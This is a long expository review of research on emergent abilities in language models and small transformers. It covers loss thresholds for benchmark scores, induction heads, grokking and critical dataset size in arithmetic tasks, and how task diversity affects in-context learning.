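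On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start of training. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The 28 smaller runs all ended close to chance on these four tests. Du and colleagues think the pattern differs because these tests are harder. The reading test RACE has a similar format to MMLU, but its questions are about a passage the model has just been given, while MMLU requires outside knowledge.

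This is good evidence of a threshold but weaker evidence of a sudden rise, because below a loss of 2.2, scores climbed gradually as the loss fell, and each further drop in loss takes more tokens than the one before.

A threshold in loss can be turned into a threshold in tokens with Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. If η is the loss at which an ability appears, a model has the ability once

A/N^α + B/D^β < η − E

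Suppose E is 1.7 and η is 2.2, so the penalties for limited size and limited data must add up to less than 0.5. A model with a size penalty of 0.2 has to bring its data penalty below 0.3. A smaller model with a size penalty of 0.4 has to bring it below 0.1, which takes about 39 times as many tokens if β is 0.3. A model with a size penalty above 0.5 can't get the total below 0.5, however much text it is trained on.

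This holds only for models that share a corpus, a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and an architecture. Du and colleagues also tested Meta's LLaMA models, which were trained on a different corpus, and found that the four sizes again mostly shared one curve. But the LLaMA scores came from question-answering and common-sense tests, which have no threshold, so the threshold of 2.2 comes from a single corpus.

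Because of the condition about the corpus, the result also doesn't cover data quality. Changing the text changes what the loss measures. If a developer deletes pages of random serial numbers, the average loss falls because the remaining text is easier to predict, even if the model has learned nothing more. If the developer adds difficult mathematics, the loss may rise while the model gets better at mathematics. As Du and colleagues acknowledge, a loss of 2.2 on one corpus therefore doesn't mean the same as 2.2 on another. They suggest using a shared set of held-out text to compare models trained on different corpora.

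Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *LLMs on the Line*, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. They measured every model's loss on the same held-out web text and on the right answers to test questions. Models trained on the same corpus stayed close to one curve relating the two losses, and model size, tokenizer and even large changes in architecture made little difference. Changing the training corpus moved the curve substantially. Two models can therefore predict web text equally well but differ on the test questions because they were trained on different data. The study doesn't locate any jumps, since it measured loss on the answers instead of accuracy. In one case, the loss on a science test followed the usual smooth curve even though the model never scored above chance.

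### Abilities that appear partway through training

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports abrupt jumps on single prompts for Pythia, a family of open models with 154 published checkpoints per training run. Each run lasted 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. The prompts tested four simple abilities: copying a sequence, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

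The timing of each jump varied by chance, but on average the abilities appeared earlier in larger models. All ten runs with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to copy the test sequence. Some smaller models also learned to copy it, but others of the same size still could not after training on 300 billion tokens.

The researchers recovered most of each gain by transferring attention patterns from the first checkpoint that succeeded into the one just before it. They transferred patterns from up to 16 attention heads, which select the earlier tokens the network uses for a prediction, and transferring more patterns recovered more of the gain. The earlier checkpoint could evidently already do most of the other computation, but its attention heads selected the wrong tokens.

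Experiments on artificial data suggest why a network may make no visible progress for so long. Researchers trained small networks to predict rows of coloured cells, where each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before. The rule was equally simple for short and long rows, but in a longer row the network has to find the three relevant cells among more cells. With 512 cells per row, the network had made no progress after 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased its attention towards the right cells, it learned almost immediately. The network probably spends much of the flat part of the curve searching for the right attention pattern, which barely improves its predictions until the pattern is nearly complete.

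These abilities were elementary, and the models had fewer than a billion parameters. Answering a law question may depend on hundreds of separately learned facts and skills, so scores on law questions could rise much more gradually.

Even a simple ability can have more than one threshold. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a network on several interleaved number sequences, each marked with a label. When a label reappeared, the network had to resume the right sequence. It learned to continue a resumed sequence well before it learned to produce the first value from the label alone, and the two skills used separate circuits. Checkpoints of the open language model OLMo showed a similar gap in translation. The model learned to predict the second token of the answer before it learned to predict the first. A test that requires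 the whole answer would detect only the later threshold.

### Induction heads

The best-studied jump of this kind happens very early in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined 34 language models over the course of training. An induction head is an attention head that completes repeated patterns. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, the head attends to what followed the earlier "Mrs" and makes "Dursley" more likely. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which marks each token with the one before it, so standard models with a single layer never form induction heads.

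Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. The difference in loss stayed under 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then remained there. Induction heads formed during the same period. The final difference was about the same for models of very different sizes, so for this ability the amount of training mattered much more than the number of parameters.

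The change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the overall training loss, which is unusual for a single ability. In small models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. Changing the architecture so that a single layer could form these heads gave one-layer models the ability to learn in context. For large models, the evidence is only correlational. Nearly all the models processed the same text in the same order, which could have helped align when the change occurred, although some small models trained on different text went through the same change.

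The number of tokens required varies. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested five Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million parameters. They had almost no ability to copy random sequences at 1.07 billion tokens, but all five could do it by the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion. The helper head that marks preceding tokens had already formed by the earlier checkpoint, so part of the mechanism was in place before the scores rose. The result did not always last with more training, and by 67 billion tokens the induction score of one 70-million-parameter model had fallen from 0.93 to 0.36.

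Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula for the timing. It uses the batch size, b, which is the number of passages the model processes before each update of its parameters, and the length of each passage in tokens, c:

tokens needed ≈ 574,000 × b^0.63 × c^0.38

The predictions correlated closely with the observed values (r = 0.986). Model size did not significantly improve the predictions across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. With Pythia's settings (1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens), the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, somewhat earlier than the jump Howe observed.

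This seems to conflict with the finding that larger Pythia models learn to copy earlier, but the two studies measured different things. Aoyama and colleagues recorded when the attention pattern began to form, while the other study recorded when the right answer to a particular prompt became the model's top prediction. Once the pattern begins to form, larger models may need less additional training to produce the correct answer.

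### More text, more steps or more compute?

The main objection to all these results is that more tokens also mean more training steps and more compute. Perhaps the network only needed longer to find a solution, and the extra text itself contributed nothing. Checkpoints from a single run can't show whether this is true.

Changing the batch size separates tokens from steps. With passages of 1,024 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues' formula gives these thresholds for induction heads:

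| Passages per update | Steps needed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 780 | 407 million |

Both the amount of text and the number of updates matter, since neither the token counts nor the step counts are equal across batch sizes. Larger batches make each update more useful, but not in proportion to the extra text.

Compute is easier to rule out for this ability, because induction heads don't appear at a fixed amount of compute. A model with 7 billion parameters uses 140 times as many operations per token as one with 50 million, yet the formula gives both the same threshold in tokens.

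The content of the text also matters, because extra steps and compute don't help a model learn an ability that would never improve its predictions on that text. Aoyama and colleagues kept the model, batch size, passage length and number of tokens the same, and varied the share of passages in which some pair of neighbouring tokens occurred more than once. When only 30% of passages had such a repeat, no induction heads formed within a billion tokens. With higher shares they did form, and they became stronger as the share rose, but they did not appear significantly earlier. Howe ran a more extreme version with small networks and an artificial language. All 30 networks trained on text with repeated sequences learned to copy, and none of the ten trained on the same language without repeats did.

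No equally clean experiment exists for exams or word problems. Du and colleagues' results are evidence against compute as the deciding factor, because splitting the same compute differently between parameters and tokens can change the loss, and therefore the score. But their experiments didn't separate the effect of more tokens from the effect of more training steps.

*Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) classifies skills by comparing models trained with the same amount of compute. It calls a skill data-hungry if the best model for it is smaller, and trained on more tokens, than the best model overall. It calls a skill capacity-hungry if the reverse is true. Holding compute fixed removes the objection about compute, but it means that model size changes along with the amount of data.

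None of these designs compares new text with repeated text.

### Small models trained on trillions of tokens

Since GPT-3, developers have trained far smaller models on far more text, partly because small models are cheaper to run. Du and colleagues cite the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA as an early example. It beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute, which they attribute to both its larger number of training tokens and better filtering of the text.

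SmolLM2, a family of open models from the company Hugging Face, goes much further. Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025), in *SmolLM2*, describe training its largest version, with 1.7 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens. That is about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters and 37 times its tokens, for roughly a third of its compute. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026) gives MMLU scores for all three sizes, tested with five worked examples in the prompt:

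| Model | Parameters | Tokens processed | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, smallest | 135 million | 2 trillion | 25.2% |
| SmolLM2, middle | 360 million | 4 trillion | 25.0% |
| SmolLM2, largest | 1.7 billion | 11 trillion | 50.1% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 43.9% |

So a model doesn't need anywhere near 175 billion parameters to score above chance on MMLU. The two smaller models still scored near chance, although they were trained on more tokens per parameter than the largest one. They may be too small for the test, but they were also trained on fewer tokens in total, so the table doesn't show whether 11 trillion tokens would have been enough.

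The 1.7-billion-parameter model's training record comes closer to showing a jump. Ben Allal and colleagues found that when the model had to answer MMLU questions with a letter from A to D, it scored above chance only after the second stage of training, which ran from 6 to 8 trillion tokens. They suggest that very long training can give small models abilities usually associated with larger ones.

In earlier trials, models of the same size had already reached up to 37.5% on MMLU after only 350 billion tokens, apparently under the other common scoring method, which compares the probabilities of the written-out answers. If so, the model had much of the knowledge long before, and the late improvement came from learning to use the letter format. The developers also changed the data at 6 trillion tokens, doubling the share of code to 20% and adding mathematical web pages, so either the longer training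 or the new mixture could have caused the improvement.

Its mathematics scores illustrate how misleading the token count alone can be:

| Tokens processed | Mathematics in the latest stage's data | Average mathematics score | Average code score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 trillion | none | 3.2 | 8.9 |
| 8 trillion | 5% | 3.7 | 10.6 |
| 10 trillion | about 10% | 7.3 | 16.8 |
| 11 trillion | 14% | 22.1 | 23.2 |

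When the mathematics score is plotted against training tokens, it shows what looks like an emergent jump at around 10 trillion, but this rise probably came more from changes in the last stage of training than from the total number of tokens. After six trillion tokens of mostly web text, the model was still almost unable to do mathematics. In the last stage, the developers introduced their best mathematical text, including a small amount of material based on the practice questions for GSM8K. They also lowered the learning rate, the size of each parameter update, steadily to zero, which often improves scores by itself.

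Comparisons across many small models also mix the effects of data quantity and quality. *Small Language Models*, a 2024 survey, found only a weak relationship between training tokens and accuracy, especially beyond a trillion tokens, because differences in data quality often outweighed differences in quantity.

A better approach is to follow one model with a fixed set of tests, as *ZGCM-1* (2026) does for an open model specialised in mathematics and web search. Its developers tested 54 checkpoints between 40 billion and 4.19 trillion tokens. Further general pretraining brought increasingly uneven gains across the tests, so they changed the data mixture for the next stage. SmolLM2 lacks a comparison with a second 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the original mixture for all 11 trillion tokens. One full run cost about $250,000 in computing, and Ben Allal and colleagues adjusted the mixture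 during that run instead of paying for several.

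## Is there a minimum number of distinct examples for generalisation?

Researchers can separate the effect of new examples from that of longer training by fixing the network's size and the number of training steps, and varying only the number of distinct examples in the training set. With a smaller set, the network sees each example more often. The clearest experiments use arithmetic, because researchers can list every possible question and choose what fraction of them the network sees.

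### Grokking on arithmetic tables

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks of about 400,000 parameters to fill in the gaps in tables of equations. One table had 9,312 equations for division modulo 97, and the network trained on a random half of them. In modular arithmetic, numbers start again from zero at the modulus, as hours do on a clock, so 95 + 5 equals 3 modulo 97. Division undoes multiplication in the same system. The network saw each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no hint of its size or order, so it could learn what the symbols meant only from the equations.

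The network got almost all of the training equations right within 1,000 steps. On the other half of the table, it hardly improved until about 100,000 steps, and it approached 100% accuracy only after nearly a million. Power and colleagues called this pattern grokking, where a network first memorises its training examples and then, much later and often suddenly, begins to solve ones it has never seen.

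The delay depends on the number of distinct equations. With plenty, accuracy on seen and unseen equations rises almost together, but the gap widens quickly as the number falls. Power and colleagues measured this on a table of 14,400 equations about rearranging five objects. When the training set was 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the table (144 equations) increased the time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes training roughly five to eight times longer. The time to memorise the training equations hardly changed. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) shows the same lengthening for a modular arithmetic table as the training set shrinks from 33% to 30%.

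Over this range, networks with less data took longer to learn but still reached 100% accuracy. However, most of these experiments stopped at 100,000 steps, so a network that would have needed 200,000 counts as a failure. A plot of accuracy against dataset size can therefore show an emergent jump at a size that would change if the researchers trained the networks for longer.

The amount of data needed also depends on the operation. Addition, where the order of the numbers doesn't matter, took fewer examples than subtraction. For a more complicated formula, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network only memorised its training examples within the step limit, even with 95% of the table.

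*Why Do You Grok?*, by Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, gives a mathematical reason why the fraction of the table matters early in training. At that stage, a network's parameters have barely moved, and it behaves approximately like a simpler method that can't develop new internal features. The paper proves that, in this phase, a network that treats all the symbols alike cannot do well on modular addition unless it has seen at least a constant fraction of all possible pairs. Networks that train past this phase can generalise from substantially fewer pairs.

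### Why memorising gets more expensive

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that there is also a minimum number of distinct examples that longer training cannot remove. They describe the network as containing two internal mechanisms, or circuits, for turning a question into an answer. The memorising circuit stores the training equations one by one, while the generalising circuit applies a rule. Earlier researchers had found the rule for modular addition. The network represents each number as a rotation around a circle, combines the two rotations and gets the answer from where they end.

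Both circuits get the training equations right, so accuracy on those equations can't decide between them. The deciding factor is weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that developers commonly add to the training objective:

total loss = prediction error + α × ½ × (parameter norm)²

The parameter norm is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Even when the network gets every answer right, it can reduce its prediction error further by becoming more confident, which means giving the right answer a higher output score. Higher scores usually require larger parameters, which increase the penalty. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces a high score with a small parameter norm. If the generalising circuit is more efficient, training can lower the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorising circuit.

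This explains the delay if the network also learns the memorising circuit faster. Varma and colleagues checked this in a small simulation with both circuits built in. When the generalising circuit was more efficient but slower to learn, grokking occurred. When they made the generalising circuit less efficient, the error on unseen examples never fell. When they made the two circuits equally fast to learn, the error fell straight away.

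The size of the training set matters because the memorising circuit has to store each new equation, which requires a larger parameter norm to keep the same output score. The generalising circuit already gives the right answer to the new equation, so it doesn't have to change. In an invented example, the generalising circuit requires a norm of 30 for a certain output score regardless of the number of equations, while the memorising circuit requires 20 for 500 equations and 40 for 2,000. Training should then produce a network that mostly memorises with 500 equations and one that mostly generalises with 2,000. The critical dataset size is the number of equations in between at which both circuits require the same norm.

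To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which they could only memorise, and others on large training sets, which made them use the rule almost entirely. To reach the same output score, the memorising networks needed a larger norm as the dataset grew, while the others needed the same norm at every size. Results varied a lot between random seeds, probably because each circuit has many versions, some more efficient than others.

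### Losing the rule, and learning half of it

If memorising is more efficient below the critical size, a network that has already learned the rule should lose it when it continues training on too few examples. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole table of addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 equations, and then continued training on only a small part of it. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the rest of the table fell to nearly zero, while the networks still got every equation in the subset right. Final accuracy showed a sharp transition as subset size changed. They called the reversal "ungrokking" and also found it on many other arithmetic and permutation tasks.

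This is the best evidence that the threshold is more than a limit on training time, because these networks started with the rule and lost it without seeing any new data.

The other prediction was that near the critical dataset size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient, training might settle on one of them or end with a mixture that solves only some of the unseen equations. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 equations. At least six clearly ended with partial generalisation, and in the main example accuracy on unseen equations settled at 83%. Many others stayed at an intermediate accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully. One network trained on 1,532 equations, 12% of the table, rose to about 55% after 8 million passes, stayed there for another 10 million and then reached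 100%.

The strength of weight decay should not change the critical size, because a stronger penalty affects both circuits without changing which one is penalised less. Varma and colleagues repeated the ungrokking experiment with a range of weight decay strengths, and the curves of final accuracy against subset size overlapped almost perfectly. The same was true for most of the other tasks.

This need not conflict with Power and colleagues' finding that adding weight decay more than halved the number of examples a network needed, compared with most other changes to training. They compared networks after 100,000 steps, and weight decay speeds up the change from memorising to generalising. It can therefore reduce the number of examples a network needs to generalise within a fixed number of steps, even if the number needed with unlimited training stays the same.

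A more serious problem is that networks can grok without weight decay, as the one in the million-step division experiment did. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suspect that the ordinary training procedure has a similar but weaker effect, and that weight decay adds to it.

### How fixed is the critical size?

The critical dataset size also depends on how the network starts. In experiments on addition modulo 113, a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 equations to reach 70% accuracy on unseen ones. Networks that had already learned the rule kept about the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept", since the starting values and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds.

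Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, also lowered the threshold, using distillation. In this method, a network learns partly from the output probabilities of another network, called the teacher. On addition and subtraction modulo 107, no network trained from scratch on 25% of the table or less generalised. New networks generalised from 20% of the table, even without weight decay, when they learned from a teacher that had already grokked the same operation modulo 113.

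Singh and colleagues describe generalisation below 25% as impossible without a teacher, but they stopped training after 30,000 iterations. The network that eventually generalised from 12% of a similar table needed 18 million passes, so their threshold is probably a limit on what a network can learn in 30,000 iterations. They also found that the parameter norm kept rising while their networks generalised, which they take as evidence against explanations based on weight decay. The result does show that generalisation doesn't require a falling norm. But a teacher's probabilities carry information about the rule that the bare answers lack, so distillation may simply make the rule easier to find.

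### From arithmetic to written reviews

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, looked for the same threshold in ordinary text. They trained very small transformers from scratch, mostly with a single layer. For the text tasks, they multiplied the starting parameters by ten and used weak weight decay, which slowed generalisation enough to make a delay visible. They define the critical size as the smallest number of training examples with which a network reaches a chosen accuracy on unseen examples, a definition that doesn't require comparing two circuits.

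| Task | Training examples available | What changed with more examples |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 9,576 | Below 50% accuracy with 1,500 examples, about 100% with 2,000 |
| IMDB: is a film review positive or negative? | 21,072 | From about 67% accuracy to about 80%, gradually |
| Yelp: is a customer review positive or negative? | 352,232 | Only about 5% better with the full set than with a tenth of it |
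| A classification task based on biomedical questions | 6,500 | From slow generalisation to fast generalisation |

On the film reviews, a network could still improve suddenly during training. In one run, it got nearly all the training reviews right while scoring 50% on new ones, which is chance, and after about 350,000 steps it jumped to about 87%. But when Zhu and colleagues varied the number of reviews, final accuracy changed gradually. Even the networks with too little data scored about 67%, well above chance. The Yelp result is even weaker evidence of a minimum, because a tenth of the data, about 35,000 reviews, was already nearly enough.

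Of these four tasks, only arithmetic shows a clear emergent jump as the amount of training data grows. When accuracy rises gradually, the critical size depends on the target accuracy the researchers choose. For the film reviews, a target of 80% gives a larger critical size than a target of 70%.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that text gives a smoother curve because a larger dataset contains many correlations that a network can pick up one at a time. This fits Varma and colleagues' earlier explanation of sharp jumps, which requires that there is nothing useful to learn between memorising the examples and finding the full rule. A network that learns language needs spelling, grammar and facts, among other things, and each of these probably takes different resources and is learned at a different speed. The word "dreadful" in a film review, for example, is a useful clue even to a network that can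 interpret nothing else in the review.

Zhu and colleagues also found that the critical size grew with the size of the model. When they varied the width of the network from 16 to 256 and the share of the film reviews from 10% to 100%, wider networks needed more reviews to reach 80%. So did networks with more layers. This is the opposite of the usual pattern in language models, where larger models reach the same loss with less data. The unusual starting parameters and weak regularisation may be responsible, as Zhu and colleagues partly acknowledge, so the finding may not hold for normally trained models. In arithmetic, model size also affects whether generalisation is delayed. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) found that small networks generalised without a delay, and that grokking began at around the size where memorising became faster than generalising.

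It is also unclear how much this applies to pretraining. The arithmetic networks train on the same few thousand equations many thousands of times, whereas GPT-3 trained on its most repeated source, Wikipedia, only about three times. Large language models also never memorise their whole training set. A minimum number of examples could still matter for a skill that appears rarely in the text, but these experiments don't test that.

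### Equal training, different numbers of examples

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, ran a more systematic comparison across many tasks. They trained the same four-layer transformer on between 256 and 65,536 distinct examples. Every run processed 524,288 examples in total (2,048 steps of 256 examples each), which meant 8 passes through the largest training set and 2,048 through the smallest. For a given task and input length, the network's size, the data processed and the compute were all equal, so any difference in results came from the number of distinct examples.

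In one task, the network had to tell whether a particular link was in a list of links between points. The smallest training set that worked had 4,096 examples for up to 32 points, and 16,384 for 64 or 256 points. With 128 points, the best run narrowly missed the required score. Each training set was four times the size of the one before, so the true minimum could be little more than a quarter of these numbers, and the results don't show how sharply performance rose.

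These successes depended on extra feedback. Altabaa and colleagues put the question before the list and told the network, for every link in the list, whether it was the one being asked about. When they put the question last and gave feedback only on the final yes-or-no answer, the same network failed even with 65,536 examples. For this task, how much the network could learn from each example mattered more than the number of examples.

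More examples did not help with parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. There are only 256 possible eight-digit strings, so a training set of 65,536 contains each one about 256 times. In five runs with that training set, the network got only 50–59% of its training examples right, where guessing gives 50%. It failed to memorise the answers even though it was trained on every possible string, so the obstacle was the training process and not a lack of data.

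Results on longer binary addition problems fell between these cases. Accuracy kept improving with more examples but varied widely between seeds. Altabaa and colleagues used no weight decay and trained for 2,048 steps, which is short compared with most grokking experiments. Their results therefore describe how many examples a network needs to generalise quickly, and some of the failures might disappear with longer training.

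### When repeated examples help

In the studies described so far, fewer distinct examples meant slower learning or none. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) found that repetition can also make an ability appear sooner. It studied a simplified network that receives a sequence of T tokens, each a list of d numbers, and has to compute an answer from just one token. At first the network spreads its attention evenly, so the relevant token contributes only 1/T of what it takes in, and learning is very slow. As the network starts to learn what to do with that token, it pays more attention to the token, which speeds up the rest of the learning. The error therefore stays flat for a long time and then drops sharply.

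Repetition can shorten the flat stretch in two ways. If the relevant token appears B times in the same sequence, its initial share of the attention is B times larger, and the flat stretch becomes about B times shorter. The other way is to use one particular token as the relevant one in a fraction p of all training sequences. The length of the flat stretch is then proportional to

√d × T / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

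With d = 64, using the same token half of the time makes the flat stretch about four times shorter than with no repetition. The network quickly learns to handle the repeated token and, in doing so, learns where to look, which makes the other tokens easier to learn.

Zucchet and colleagues found the same effect in small transformers on a more realistic task. Each sequence listed pairs of symbols and then repeated one symbol, and the model had to produce the other symbol in that pair. A model can do this with an induction head. Repetition within a sequence made the ability appear up to four times sooner, and repetition across sequences up to twice as soon. The test sequences contained no repetition, so the models had learned more than the repeated cases.

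Too much repetition had the opposite effect. If the queried symbol usually appears several times in a sequence, the model can do well by choosing its most frequent partner, but this shortcut fails on sequences without repeats. Some of these models began to improve on the test late in training, as in grokking, probably because a few training sequences still had no repeats. Even where repetition helped, Zucchet and colleagues expect varied data to give better results if training runs long enough.

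These findings are compatible with a critical dataset size, because the models kept receiving new sequences and only parts of the data recurred. Memorising all of those sequences would have taken a lot of capacity. In the arithmetic experiments, the whole training set recurred, and below a certain size it took less capacity to store than the rule. Repetition is therefore most likely to help when the main difficulty is finding the right information in the input and the rest of the data stays varied. Zucchet and colleagues cite a matching experiment by Charton and Kempe, in which transformers learned some arithmetic tasks much faster when a subset of the examples appeared more often than the others.

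## Is there a minimum variety of tasks for solving new ones?

The arithmetic networks had only one rule to learn, so every unseen question was another example of a familiar task. But users of language models often expect in-context learning to work even on tasks unlike anything in the training text. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) asked how many different tasks a network has to train on before it can learn a new one from examples in the prompt.

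### Regression problems from a fixed list

They chose a problem for which they could calculate the best possible answers. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights, w. An example consists of eight random inputs and a target, which is the weighted sum of the inputs plus some random noise:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

A sequence contains up to 16 examples of the same task, and the network predicts each target from the examples before it. It never receives the weights themselves.

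Raventós and colleagues drew M tasks at random before training and trained the network only on those. Each sequence had new inputs and noise, so none occurred twice. In the main comparison, the eight-layer base model always trained on 128 million sequences (500,000 steps of 256). This kept model size, compute, tokens processed and the amount of distinct data equal, and only the number of tasks changed. But having more tasks meant fewer sequences for each, from 2 million with 64 tasks to about 3,900 with 32,768.

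Two known methods show what the network could be doing. The narrow solution assumes that the hidden weights belong to one of the M training tasks. It compares each of them with the examples so far and averages them, giving each task a weight proportional to

exp(−(sum of squared errors) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. For the training tasks, no method does better. The general solution is ridge regression, which ignores the list and fits the weights directly to the examples, with a slight pull towards zero to limit the effect of noise. It is the best method when the task can be any random draw, including ones that are not on the list.

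Suppose there is only one input, the training tasks have weights 1 and 2, and a new task has weight 3. The first two examples are x = 1, y = 3 and x = 2, y = 6. A weight of 2 fits them badly but much better than a weight of 1, so the narrow solution gives a weight of 2, however many examples follow. With a noise variance of 0.25, ridge regression gives (1×3 + 2×6) / (1² + 2² + 0.25) = 2.86, and more examples bring the estimate closer to 3.

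Training favours the narrow solution because it has the lowest error on the training tasks. A network that behaves like ridge regression has slightly higher error on those tasks, but it can solve new ones.

### The point where more data changes its effect

With up to about 64 tasks, the base model's errors closely matched those of the narrow solution. With more tasks, the model moved towards ridge regression, and with 32,768 it did about as well as ridge regression on new tasks, while the narrow solution was still much worse. The error changed smoothly as the number of tasks increased, with no sudden jump.

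Raventós and colleagues found evidence for a threshold by doubling and then quadrupling the number of sequences in each training step while keeping the tasks the same. More training on the same tasks should favour the narrow solution, and it did with 1,024 to 16,384 tasks. But with 32,768 tasks or more, the extra training moved the network closer to ridge regression. Doubling the number of steps instead gave the same threshold, between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks.

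Extra data makes networks below the threshold worse at new tasks and networks above it better, so the smooth curve gets steeper as the data grows. Raventós and colleagues infer that it would become a true jump with unlimited data per task, which is a reasonable extrapolation. The effect below the threshold also means that a developer with too few kinds of task could train for longer and get a model that is worse at new tasks.

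To check whether the networks above the threshold just needed more training to find the narrow solution, the researchers used a smaller model with four layers, whose threshold was about 2^11.5, or 2,900 tasks. With few tasks, this model first approached ridge regression and then turned back towards the narrow solution. The turn came later with more tasks, roughly in proportion to M^0.47. Above the threshold, the model did not turn back, even in runs of 2 million steps, four times the usual length. A much later turn is still possible, given how long some networks take to grok, but the sudden break in the pattern makes it less likely.

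The network might also have memorized all the training tasks, but only roughly, which would make it less tied to the exact list. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each training task in the narrow solution with a range of similar tasks and choosing the range that worked best. The network still did better on new tasks than this modified solution.

It also didn't need enough tasks to cover every possibility. With 8, 16 and 32 weights per task, the threshold was roughly 2^14, 2^15 and 2^16 tasks, so it grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the whole space grows exponentially.

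Weight decay lowered the threshold but made predictions worse. In the small model, adding layers or widening the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the network) raised the threshold, but wider embeddings made no difference in the base model. A larger network can store more separate tasks, which may be why it keeps using the narrow solution for longer. This effect would stop at the size where storage is no longer the limit. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that larger networks had a larger critical dataset size when trained on film reviews.

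*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) reports that theorists have since derived the transition mathematically for a one-layer network with simplified attention. So the transition doesn't depend on the details of one experiment, though the derivation also concerns linear regression.

### Is it the number of tasks or the data for each?

When the total amount of data is fixed, adding tasks leaves less data for each one. The network might learn a general method because it sees too little of any one task to memorise it. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) tested this in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, using sequences of six symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Each task is a table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another. The narrow solution identifies which table from the training list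 is in use, while the general one estimates the table from the pairs of symbols in the sequence so far.

Three common tasks made up 90% of the training data, and a varying number of rare tasks shared the other 10%. In a second set of runs, each rare task's share of the data stayed fixed however many there were. The table gives the logarithm of the ratio between the network's distances from the two solutions, which is negative when the network is closer to the narrow solution and positive when it is closer to the general one.

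| Rare tasks | All rare tasks share 10% of the data | Each rare task keeps the same share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4.15 | −1.28 |
| 16 | −2.99 | −1.63 |
| 64 | −1.45 | −1.45 |
| 256 | +0.90 | −0.56 |
| 1,024 | +2.99 | impossible |

The network switched to the general solution at about 150 rare tasks in the first set, but never switched in the second. Yan and colleagues conclude that the shrinking data per task drives the transition, rather than the number of tasks. Widening the network delayed the switch, from about 30 rare tasks at the smallest width to about 390 at the largest, which fits the idea that larger networks can memorise more.

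The conclusion may be too strong. The second set stopped at 256 tasks because 1,024 tasks with the same share each would need more than all of the data. In the closest possible run, 1,024 rare tasks made up 80% of the data, and the network did switch, with a value of +1.75. Each task had as much data as it would have had in the first set with 128 tasks, which is close to the switching point. Having eight times as many tasks, with the same amount of data for each, seems to have pushed the network further towards the general solution. But the share of the three common tasks also fell from 90% to 20%, which could have contributed.

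Raventós and colleagues' results also suggest that the number of tasks matters. Increasing the data to 15,625 sequences per task moved a network trained on 16,384 tasks away from ridge regression, but moved one trained on 32,768 tasks towards it. Scarce data per task can't explain this difference, because both networks had the same amount.

Yan and colleagues also found good evidence that the general solution is a separate mechanism. When they removed one small set of directions from the network's internal activity, the network lost nearly all its ability to learn new tasks from the sequence, but its performance on the common tasks hardly changed. Removing another set had mostly the opposite effect.

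### A larger number of tasks or a more relevant one?

In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers for 20,000 steps each on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks about whole numbers, such as multiplying them or adding up their digits. They then tested whether a simple linear formula could use a network's internal activity to predict properties that its training tasks had not covered. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the fit improved gradually from 0.20 with one task to 0.37 with 16. In a parallel experiment on reorderings of a list, it rose from 0.21 to 0.31 with eight tasks and then levelled off.

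One result did jump. The researchers further trained the networks on 20 examples of a new task, subtracting one from a number.

| Earlier training | Accuracy on subtracting one |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 4 tasks | 0.3% |
| 8 tasks, including adding one | 72% |
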